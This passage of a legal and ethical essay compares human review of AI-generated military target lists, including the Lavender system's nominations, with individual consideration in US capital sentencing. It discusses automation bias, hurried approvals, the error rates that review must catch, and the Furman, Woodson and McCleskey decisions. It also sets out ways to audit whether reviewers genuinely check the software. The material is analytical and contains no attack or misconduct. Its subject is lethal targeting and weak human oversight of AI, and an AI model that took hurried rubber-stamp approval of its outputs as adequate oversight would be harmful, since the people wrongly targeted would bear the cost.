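Capital jurors have far more time than B. had, and many still do not consider the defendant properly. The Capital Jury Project, which began in 1991, interviewed nearly 1,200 people who had served on about 350 capital juries in 14 states. Two of its researchers, William Bowers and Wanda Foglia, reported in 2003 that about half of the jurors had chosen a sentence before the penalty phase began, with roughly 30% choosing death and 19% life. They had not yet heard the evidence that *Woodson* and *Lockett* entitle a defendant to present.

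About 45% of the jurors interviewed did not understand that they could consider any mitigating evidence, not just the kinds listed in their instructions. Around two-thirds wrongly believed that the whole jury had to agree on a mitigating fact before any juror could use it. Asked who was most responsible for the punishment, most named the defendant or the law, and few named the jury. Jurors can therefore see the decision as partly someone else's even without a misleading statement like the prosecutor's in Caldwell's case.

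The interviews took place after the trials, so some jurors may have misremembered when they decided, and an early opinion can change. Even so, the findings show that giving people the chance to consider someone does not ensure that they do.

A defender of targeting software could reply, and would be partly right, that critics hold officers to a standard that juries do not meet. But even the jurors who decided early had sat through a trial about what the defendant had done, while B. had only the machine's nomination and a voice to go on. The law also tries to exclude jurors who would never consider mercy. Under *Morgan v. Illinois* (1992), a defendant can have a prospective juror removed if that person would vote for death after every conviction. An officer who automatically approves every confirmed fighter as a target would fail that test.

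### How many mistakes a review must catch

Human review could still be worth having if it caught most of the wrong names. Suppose software nominates 1,000 people and 100 of them are not fighters, which matches the 90% precision reported for Lavender's sample. Suppose also that the army wants 99% precision before it attacks anyone. Even if reviewers never remove a fighter by mistake, they must find 91 of the 100 errors, because a list with 900 correct names can include at most nine wrong ones.

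The table shows what weaker reviews would achieve. The second row is for a case where 10 of the mistaken names belong to women, and the fourth uses the hypothetical success rates given earlier for a two-hour search for contrary evidence.

| Review | Wrong names removed | Correct names removed | Names left | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 90.0% |
| Checking only that the target is male | 10 | 0 | 990 | 90.9% |
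| Refusing one name in ten at random | 10 | 90 | 900 | 90.0% |
| Two-hour search for contrary evidence | 60 | 50 | 890 | 95.5% |
| Review that reaches the goal | 91 | 0 | 909 | 99.0% |

An officer who spent 20 seconds on each name checking that the target is male would need about five and a half hours and would leave 90 innocent people on the list. The longer search would take 2,000 hours and still fall well short of the goal. None of the experiments suggests that hurried reviewers could find 91 of 100 mistakes, and even if they did, nine people whom the army had no right to attack would remain on the list.

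Better software makes the reviewers' task easier. If only 20 of the 1,000 names are wrong, they need to find just 11 of them to reach 99%. However, Kahn and colleagues cite a research review which found that people make more automation-bias errors when a system is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. If reviewers found half of the mistakes on the first list but only a quarter of those on the better one, 50 innocent people would remain on the first list and 15 on the better one. The better software would save lives even though it made its reviewers less attentive, so automation bias is a poor argument for keeping a worse classifier.

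### Whether a formal choice is enough

Shany and Shereshevsky argue that decision support differs in kind from autonomous weapons, even if reviewers defer to it heavily. They object to autonomous weapons because nobody can choose to spare a person whom the law allows an army to kill. An officer who defers to software presumably thinks it is better at identifying lawful targets. He can accept its identification of a target and still decide not to attack.

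They also think that formally having this choice is what matters, however much pressure he is under. Soldiers act under orders, in fear and among comrades who may urge them to break the law, yet courts convict them of war crimes. As long as a person has to approve the strike, the target can hope that this person will say no.

The comparison with war crimes shows that a hurried officer may remain responsible for what he approves, but not that he has considered the man he approved for attack. A juror who sleeps through the mitigating evidence is responsible for his vote, but he has not given the defendant a proper hearing. Caldwell's jurors kept their formal power to choose a life sentence, yet the U.S. Supreme Court overturned the death sentence because the state had encouraged them not to feel responsible for using that power. So American capital law does not always treat a formal choice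 as sufficient, although *Jones* suggests that today's Court would not look very closely at how a sentencer made that choice.

The officers who described Lavender may not have had even a formal choice. If they had to treat a nomination as an order unless the target was a woman, they had no more discretion than the jurors who convicted Woodson. Shany and Shereshevsky could answer that the officers' superiors chose to adopt the list. But those superiors approved thousands of names at once without considering each person, much as a commander who releases an autonomous weapon doesn't consider each target it selects.

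Even hurried approval gives the target slightly more protection than no approval at all. B. would have stopped the attack if he had heard a woman's voice, and he might have hesitated at a small child's. An autonomous weapon would respond to such a surprise only if its developers had prepared it to. The difference is one of degree, however. Whether decision support differs in kind from an autonomous weapon depends on the rules and working conditions of the people who use it, so the same software could differ in kind in one army and only in degree in another.

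### Signs that someone considered the person

An outsider cannot see what an officer was thinking, but can tell from a consistent pattern of decisions whether the review is real. The obvious figure to check is how often reviewers refuse a nomination. If a sample shows that 10% of nominations are wrong and reviewers refuse only 1%, they are missing at least nine mistakes in ten.

A high refusal rate proves less, because reviewers may be refusing the wrong names. The reviewer in the table who refuses names at random refuses 10% of the list, as many names as there are mistakes, but on average the share of mistakes among the approved names stays the same. An army could test whether reviewers catch mistakes by adding files it already knows to be wrong to the queue, with no strike possible on them, and counting how many are refused. It could also hide the score on some files to see whether reviewers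 reach the same conclusions without it.

The reasons that officers record also help show whether they considered the person. If every approval of the man who delivers cooking gas mentions his calls, his journeys and his frequent changes of SIM card, the reviewers are repeating what the classifier already used. A reviewer who notes that he works for a gas company, or that yesterday's video shows him unloading cylinders, has learned something that was not part of the score. Reviewers who think about each case will also take longer over the difficult ones, so a steady 20 seconds per name suggests a routine.

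All of these signs concern whether the man is a fighter. The sign closest to what *Woodson* required would be an officer sparing a man he was certain was a fighter, and could lawfully have attacked, because of something he had learned about him. Commanders often pass over lawful targets to save bombs or avoid killing bystanders, but those refusals would not count. If an army's records contain thousands of approvals and no decision to spare a fighter because of something learned about him, its officers may have the power to do so, but there is no evidence that they ever consider using it.

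## Whether human discretion makes lethal decisions less arbitrary

An officer who may spare a fighter for any reason may do so for a bad one, such as because they speak the same dialect. Another officer on the same shift may approve a strike on a fighter with an identical file. American judges have long worried that individual judgment exposes people to luck and prejudice, in addition to protecting them as arguments for human review usually assume.

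### Consistency against mercy

In *Furman*, the Supreme Court objected to death sentences that followed no discernible pattern. From *Woodson* onwards, it insisted that sentencers be free to respond to anything about the defendant that might call for mercy. These demands conflict. A state that wants juries to treat similar murderers alike has to tell them which facts to weigh, but jurors who may respond to any fact will sometimes disagree about which facts matter.

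Antonin Scalia set out the conflict in his separate opinion in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Walton v. Arizona* (1990). Walton argued that Arizona had given his sentencing judge too much freedom to choose death and too little freedom to choose prison. Four justices accepted both complaints, but Scalia replied that choosing between death and prison is a single choice, so a logical observer would say the complaints could not both be right.

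The Court's usual answer was that *Furman* governs eligibility for the death penalty and *Woodson* governs selection among eligible defendants. Scalia thought this restated the puzzle without explaining why the Constitution requires strict limits on the reasons for death but almost none on the reasons for mercy. A state could just as well, he reasoned, list the mitigating factors in advance, call the defendants who meet them "mercy eligibles", and let juries choose among them on any aggravating ground. As he could not apply both rules, he kept *Furman* and dropped *Woodson* and *Lockett*. He argued that a randomly imposed death sentence might be an "unusual" punishment, but that an automatic one could not be if states had traditionally punished the crime with death.

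Harry Blackmun drew the opposite conclusion four years later. Bruce Callins had killed a man while robbing a Texas bar because the man was too slow to hand over his wallet (Gillman, Graber and Whittington, *Callins v. Collins*). Hours before Callins's scheduled execution, the Supreme Court refused to hear his appeal, and Blackmun alone dissented. He reviewed the Court's attempts to make the death penalty both fair and consistent and judged that they had failed. He declared that he would no longer "tinker with the machinery of death" (Milestone Documents, *Harry Blackmun*), and argued that if the state could not satisfy both demands, it should stop executing people. Scalia answered, in an opinion published with the dissent, that the Fifth Amendment clearly permits the death penalty (U.S. Supreme Court, 1994).

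Both solutions have counterparts in war. An army that followed Scalia would write detailed targeting rules and forbid officers to depart from them, and a machine could then apply those rules. A government that followed Blackmun would give up the planned killings it is free to stop.

A third response is that the conflict was never real. Howe (2007), in *Furman's Mythical Mandate*, argues that the Court talked about consistency after *Furman* but never seriously pursued it. By Scalia's own count, which supports this claim, the Court overturned only two death sentences between 1976 and 1990 because the sentencer had too little guidance. In Howe's view, individual consideration is meant to prevent undeserved death sentences instead. A consistency rule would be an odd way to do that, because a state could satisfy it by executing everyone who met some brutal standard and would break it by showing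 one prisoner unearned mercy.

This also answers Scalia's question about the unequal treatment of death and mercy, because only a bad reason for death can lead to an undeserved execution. But anyone who defends individual consideration this way must give up the claim that it makes outcomes less arbitrary. It may save people who should not die while leaving the choice among the rest to chance or something worse.

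### Who received death in Georgia

Warren McCleskey, a black man, robbed a furniture store in Georgia with three other armed men. One of the robbers killed a white police officer who had answered a silent alarm. McCleskey admitted the robbery but denied firing the shot. The jury convicted him of murder. The defence offered no mitigating evidence, and the jury found two aggravating circumstances and chose the death penalty.

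His lawyers later challenged the sentence with a study by David Baldus, Charles Pulaski and George Woodworth, who had collected data on more than 2,000 Georgia murder cases from the 1970s. The opinion in the U.S. Supreme Court's *McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987) gives the raw results:

| Defendant and victim | Prosecutor sought death | Defendant received death |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Black defendant, white victim | 70% | 22% |
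| White defendant, white victim | 32% | 8% |
| White defendant, black victim | 19% | 3% |
| Black defendant, black victim | 15% | 1% |

Comparing defendants by their own race alone would have hidden this pattern. Overall, 4% of black defendants and 7% of white defendants were sentenced to death, because most black defendants were accused of killing black people, and those cases rarely ended in a death sentence.

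Raw figures could mislead if killings of white people were typically worse crimes, so Baldus took account of 230 other variables that might explain the gap. In a model that controlled for 39 of them, defendants charged with killing white people were 4.3 times as likely to be sentenced to death as those charged with killing black people. The defendant's own race made little difference. The effect of the victim's race was strongest in cases of intermediate severity, where 34.4% of defendants with white victims were sentenced to death, compared with 14.4% of those with black victims. Baldus testified that race had no effect in the very worst cases because everyone agreed on the sentence. Race mattered where jurors and prosecutors had a real choice, and he placed McCleskey's case in that range.

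The trial judge rejected this evidence. He found gaps in the data and thought the questionnaires had missed some of what made each crime better or worse. He also noted that the statistical significance of race dropped sharply when the researchers added 20 more variables to their largest model. These criticisms were reasonable, but he misread a statistic when he said the model failed to predict the outcome in half of the cases. The model accounted for a little under half of the variation in sentences, which is not the share of cases it predicted correctly. Death sentences were so rare that anyone who predicted a lesser sentence every time would have been right in more than nine cases out of ten.

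The Supreme Court assumed that the study was sound and still upheld the death sentence, five to four. Lewis Powell, who had helped write the lead opinion in *Woodson*, held that McCleskey had to prove that someone in his own case had acted with a discriminatory purpose. The study could not prove that, since McCleskey's own expert had testified that such models describe averages and cannot explain a particular sentence. Powell acknowledged that the Court had accepted statistics as proof of discrimination by employers and by officials who select jurors. But he reasoned that those decisions involve fewer people and fewer relevant facts, and that courts can ask the people responsible to explain the figures. Each capital jury is different, and courts may not question jurors about their motives. Because criminal justice depends on discretion, Powell required "exceptionally clear proof" that someone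 had abused it.

The Court also rejected McCleskey's other argument, that the figures showed the system was arbitrary and the punishment therefore cruel and unusual. Powell wrote that chances for leniency do not make the remaining death sentences arbitrary, and that a jury's task is to make "uniquely human judgments that defy codification". He added that if McCleskey won, prisoners could bring similar claims against every other kind of sentence. Haberman, in *Furman's Phoenix in McCleskey's Flaw*, objects that this worry contradicts the Court's principle that death is different from other punishments. The objection is a good one because the Court had relied on that difference to require individual consideration only in capital cases, and it could have limited a ruling for McCleskey to those cases too.

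Scott Phillips and Justin Marceau later followed the same defendants to the end of their cases. According to the Death Penalty Information Center's *35 Years After McCleskey v. Kemp*, they found that Georgia had executed 22 of the 972 people convicted of killing a white victim, a rate 17 times as high as for those convicted of killing a black victim. The exact ratio is uncertain because executions were rare in both groups, but appeals had not closed the gap.

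Georgia had built its system around individual consideration, and on this evidence the victim's race still influenced who was sentenced to death. There is no obvious reason officers reviewing targets would be immune to a similar bias. But Powell's reasons for discounting the statistics are much weaker for an army. A targeting staff is closer to an employer than to hundreds of separate juries, because it is a single organization that applies common criteria to thousands of files, and superiors may ask any officer to explain his decisions. An army could run its own version of the Baldus study by comparing approval rates for nominees with similar files from different ethnic groups or districts, especially those with borderline scores.

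### Real soldiers and imagined machines

In *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023), the international lawyer Kevin Jon Heller makes a similar point about soldiers. He argues that opponents of autonomous weapons compare them with a soldier who does not exist, one who sees accurately, reasons well, controls his anger and does what he intends. Psychologists have found that bias, fear, anger and exhaustion distort human decisions, especially in danger and uncertainty. Compassion sometimes restrains soldiers, but Heller thinks the other emotions that come with it do more harm than it does good. He expects that machines will eventually comply with the law of war better than people do.

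He also argues that when a machine attacks, the people who chose its targeting rules have decided to kill, not the machine, which only carries out those rules. This correction is fair, but it does not answer Heyns's objection that those people decided too early and without knowing whom they would kill.

In a 2025 *Harvard National Security Journal* symposium on Heller's article, Schwarz and Renic, who oppose autonomous weapons, reply that no serious critic thinks soldiers are mostly good. They object that a machine cannot understand what it means to kill someone, and the law of war assumes an agent who can, however flawed. They also say that Heller himself idealizes machines, because he compares people's actual record with what machines are promised to do. Some of his evidence for machine vision came from companies, including a promotional video for a product that detects weapons in shopping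 malls and hotels. A detector that is right 95% of the time in a hotel lobby may do far worse on a battlefield, where people hide and camouflage their weapons.

Heller (2025), in *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, accepts that companies' claims deserve suspicion and that nobody knows how fast the technology will improve. But he judges autonomous weapons against soldiers. A state may use one in a given situation only if it can show that the weapon would obey the law there at least as well as soldiers would. Weapons might soon meet this standard at sea and in the air, but might never meet it in a crowded city. He asks what moral reason there could be to prefer soldiers who kill more civilians.

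Heller adds that the law of war already has a "machine logic". Its rules mostly depend on what an attacker can see, such as a uniform or raised hands, because soldiers are bad at reading intentions. The rules do work this way for a conscript marching in a column, but much less so for a man in ordinary clothes whom analysts have identified from his telephone calls. Heller's argument is therefore weakest for the people that targeting software is most useful for finding.

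Another contributor, Marta Bo, objected that setting humans against machines is largely artificial because most armies are combining the two. Heller agrees that this matters, and concludes that people should be involved only when the machine can't be trusted, because a reviewer who distrusts accurate software will only make the results worse. This follows if the reviewer's only task is to catch mistakes about who is a lawful target. But someone who thinks people should also be able to spare lawful targets will want a human involved however accurate the software becomes.

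### The freedom to hold fire

While fighting in the Spanish Civil War, George Orwell saw a half-dressed enemy soldier jump out of a trench and run along the top of it, holding up his trousers. Orwell did not shoot. He wrote that he had come to fight fascists, but a man holding up his trousers was visibly "a fellow-creature". Walzer retells this story along with others about soldiers who chose not to kill an enemy who looked helpless, though they had every right to attack.

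Shany and Shereshevsky build their case against autonomous weapons on such stories. The law of war permits soldiers to attack lawful targets but never requires them to. It treats killing as a regrettable compromise and lets each side decide how much of the permitted violence to use. A weapon that attacks everyone it lawfully can turns that permission into something close to a command. Shany and Shereshevsky recognize that soldiers also feel hatred and fear, so their argument depends on soldiers being able to choose rather than on their being kind. Even a choice made on a whim is enough. As long as a person could decline to fire, neither side's soldiers have to regard a death as settled in advance.

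Proponents of this argument concede that it would weaken if engineers built weapons that sometimes held back, as people do, although that restraint would still be programmed.

The argument establishes less than it seems to, because people who write the rules for a weapon can also exercise restraint, for example by telling it to ignore soldiers who are bathing or unarmed. Commanders often give human soldiers orders that are stricter than the law, and they could do the same for a weapon. But they cannot foresee every case, and nobody would have thought to write a rule for the case involving trousers.

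Justice Stewart's complaint in *Furman* that death sentences strike like lightning also applies to a soldier's decision to fire or hold fire, since that decision may rest on a whim. Orwell spared the runner because the man was holding up his trousers, and might have shot him otherwise. Exposed soldiers are better off if the enemy is free to spare them, but that freedom does not make it less arbitrary who is killed.

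Heller thinks that sparing lawful targets is more likely to make war crueller than kinder because of its unintended consequences. Orwell guessed that the runner was taking a message to an officer. If the message ordered an attack, Orwell's comrades may have suffered because of his restraint. It is hard to know how often sparing a target leads to such harm, and one possible case is not enough evidence for Heller's general claim. But the risk distinguishes Orwell's decision from a capital trial, where a murderer whom the jury spares normally stays in prison.

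Another problem with valuing choice for its own sake is that a soldier who can depart from his orders by sparing an enemy can also depart from them by shooting a prisoner. A targeting procedure can separate these freedoms by letting a person stop an attack but not start one.

### A reviewer who may only remove names

Capital law separates eligibility for the death penalty from selection. Jurors at the selection stage may be harsh for bad reasons, as the Georgia figures suggest, but they can impose a death sentence only on someone already found eligible.

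A targeting officer may be able to do more than refuse the names that software proposes. He may also be able to nominate others, lower the threshold score, or stretch the definition of a fighter. A hypothetical example shows how much these extra powers matter. Software nominates 500 people from a northern district and 500 from a southern one, and 50 in each group are not fighters. The reviewing officer grew up in the north and recognizes innocent explanations there more easily, so he removes 30 of the northern mistakes but only 10 of the southern ones. If he can also add names, he adds 100 southerners who seem suspicious to him, and 40 of them are not fighters.

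| | Northern non-fighters on the list | Southern non-fighters on the list | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No review | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Officer may only remove names | 20 | 40 | 60 |
| Officer may remove and add names | 20 | 80 | 100 |

The officer is equally biased in both lower rows. When he can only remove names, southerners gain less from the review because of his bias, but nobody is in more danger than they would be without him. When he can add names, southerners would be safer with no review. The first and last rows have the same total, so an army that counted only total errors would miss the change.

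The capital analogy supports having a reviewer who may only remove names, but it does not forbid people to add them. An informant may reveal a commander who never uses a telephone and whom no classifier would find. In a capital case, the facts that make someone eligible for the death penalty come from a list fixed in advance, and the state has to prove them. By the same reasoning, an officer's hunch could be enough to remove a name but never to add one. Any name an officer adds should meet the same published standard as every other name, and someone else should check that it does.

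Cheng (2024), in *Death is Disparate*, argues that even if American law let prosecutors offer the same open-ended evidence for death that the defence may offer against it, the defence would have a much harder job because it has to reconstruct a whole life. The imbalance is greater in targeting, because the software produces its score at once, while someone has to look for the facts that could clear a man. So giving an officer equal freedom to add and remove names would not give the people on the list an equal chance.

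Letting an officer only remove names from the list protects people less than it seems to in two situations. First, the staff may lower the threshold because they expect the officer to catch the extra mistakes. People whom the old threshold would have excluded then depend on him, and if he fails to remove them, he has in effect let them be added. This resembles Scalia's point that choosing death and declining to choose prison are the same decision. Second, the army may have a fixed number of aircraft and work down a ranked list. If it can make 100 strikes and the officer removes the 40th name, the 101st person takes the last place among the targets. Sparing one person can therefore lead to another's death, which doesn't happen when a defendant is spared death row. For the analogy to hold, the army has to leave the 40th place empty, or at least review the replacement as carefully as it reviewed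 the others.

Capital law can allow almost unlimited reasons for mercy because a defendant who is spared can be imprisoned instead. An army that spares a fighter may have to face him again, so a commander can reasonably limit the grounds on which officers remove confirmed fighters from a target list, or overrule their decisions. The case for letting an officer remove someone freely is much stronger when the officer doubts that the man is a fighter.

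### Whether biased sparing is unjust

Some writers think that unequal mercy wrongs nobody. Howe cites Ernest van den Haag, who argued that how a punishment is distributed among people who deserve it does not affect whether it is just. The law professors Louis Seidman and Mark Tushnet use the example of two murderers, Allen, who is black, and Bob, who is white. They ask why Allen, if he really deserves to die, should live merely because Bob wrongly escaped execution.

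This defence does not work for the southern non-fighters in the example, because they do not deserve to die and the army has no right to attack them. Each had the same claim to a careful check as a northerner, but 40 of the 50 did not get one that worked. The officer improved their position overall, but they can still complain that he did less for them than for the northerners for no good reason.

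If the officer spares northern fighters out of fellow feeling, a southern fighter's complaint is harder to identify, because he had no right to be spared and his own death would be lawful. One answer, which Howe gives for capital cases, is that racial disparities cast doubt on whether juries can judge what murderers deserve. Similarly, if an officer's approvals vary with nominees' birthplaces, we have reason to doubt that he is reading the evidence, and some of the southerners he approves as fighters may be civilians.

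Unequal mercy can also be an insult, even when every decision was permissible. In Georgia, black murder victims were among the people treated worst, because the state seldom sentenced their killers to death. John Paul Stevens, who dissented in McCleskey's case, wrote in 2010 that this pattern was a reminder of Southern lynchings, according to the Equal Justice Initiative's *The Legacy of McCleskey v. Kemp*. An army that regularly finds reasons to spare one people but not another likewise treats some lives as worth less.

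It is unjust for officers to spare people in the north more readily than people in the south because of bias, but that is a poor reason to abolish the power to spare. Killing the northerners too would make the outcome equal without helping anyone in the south. It is better to have a second officer from a different background review the southern approvals, or to apply in both districts, as a rule, a ground for mercy that officers already use in the north. Hiding each nominee's name and district from the reviewer would also remove some of the bias, but it would hide facts that might clear a man, such as the streets where he delivers cooking gas.
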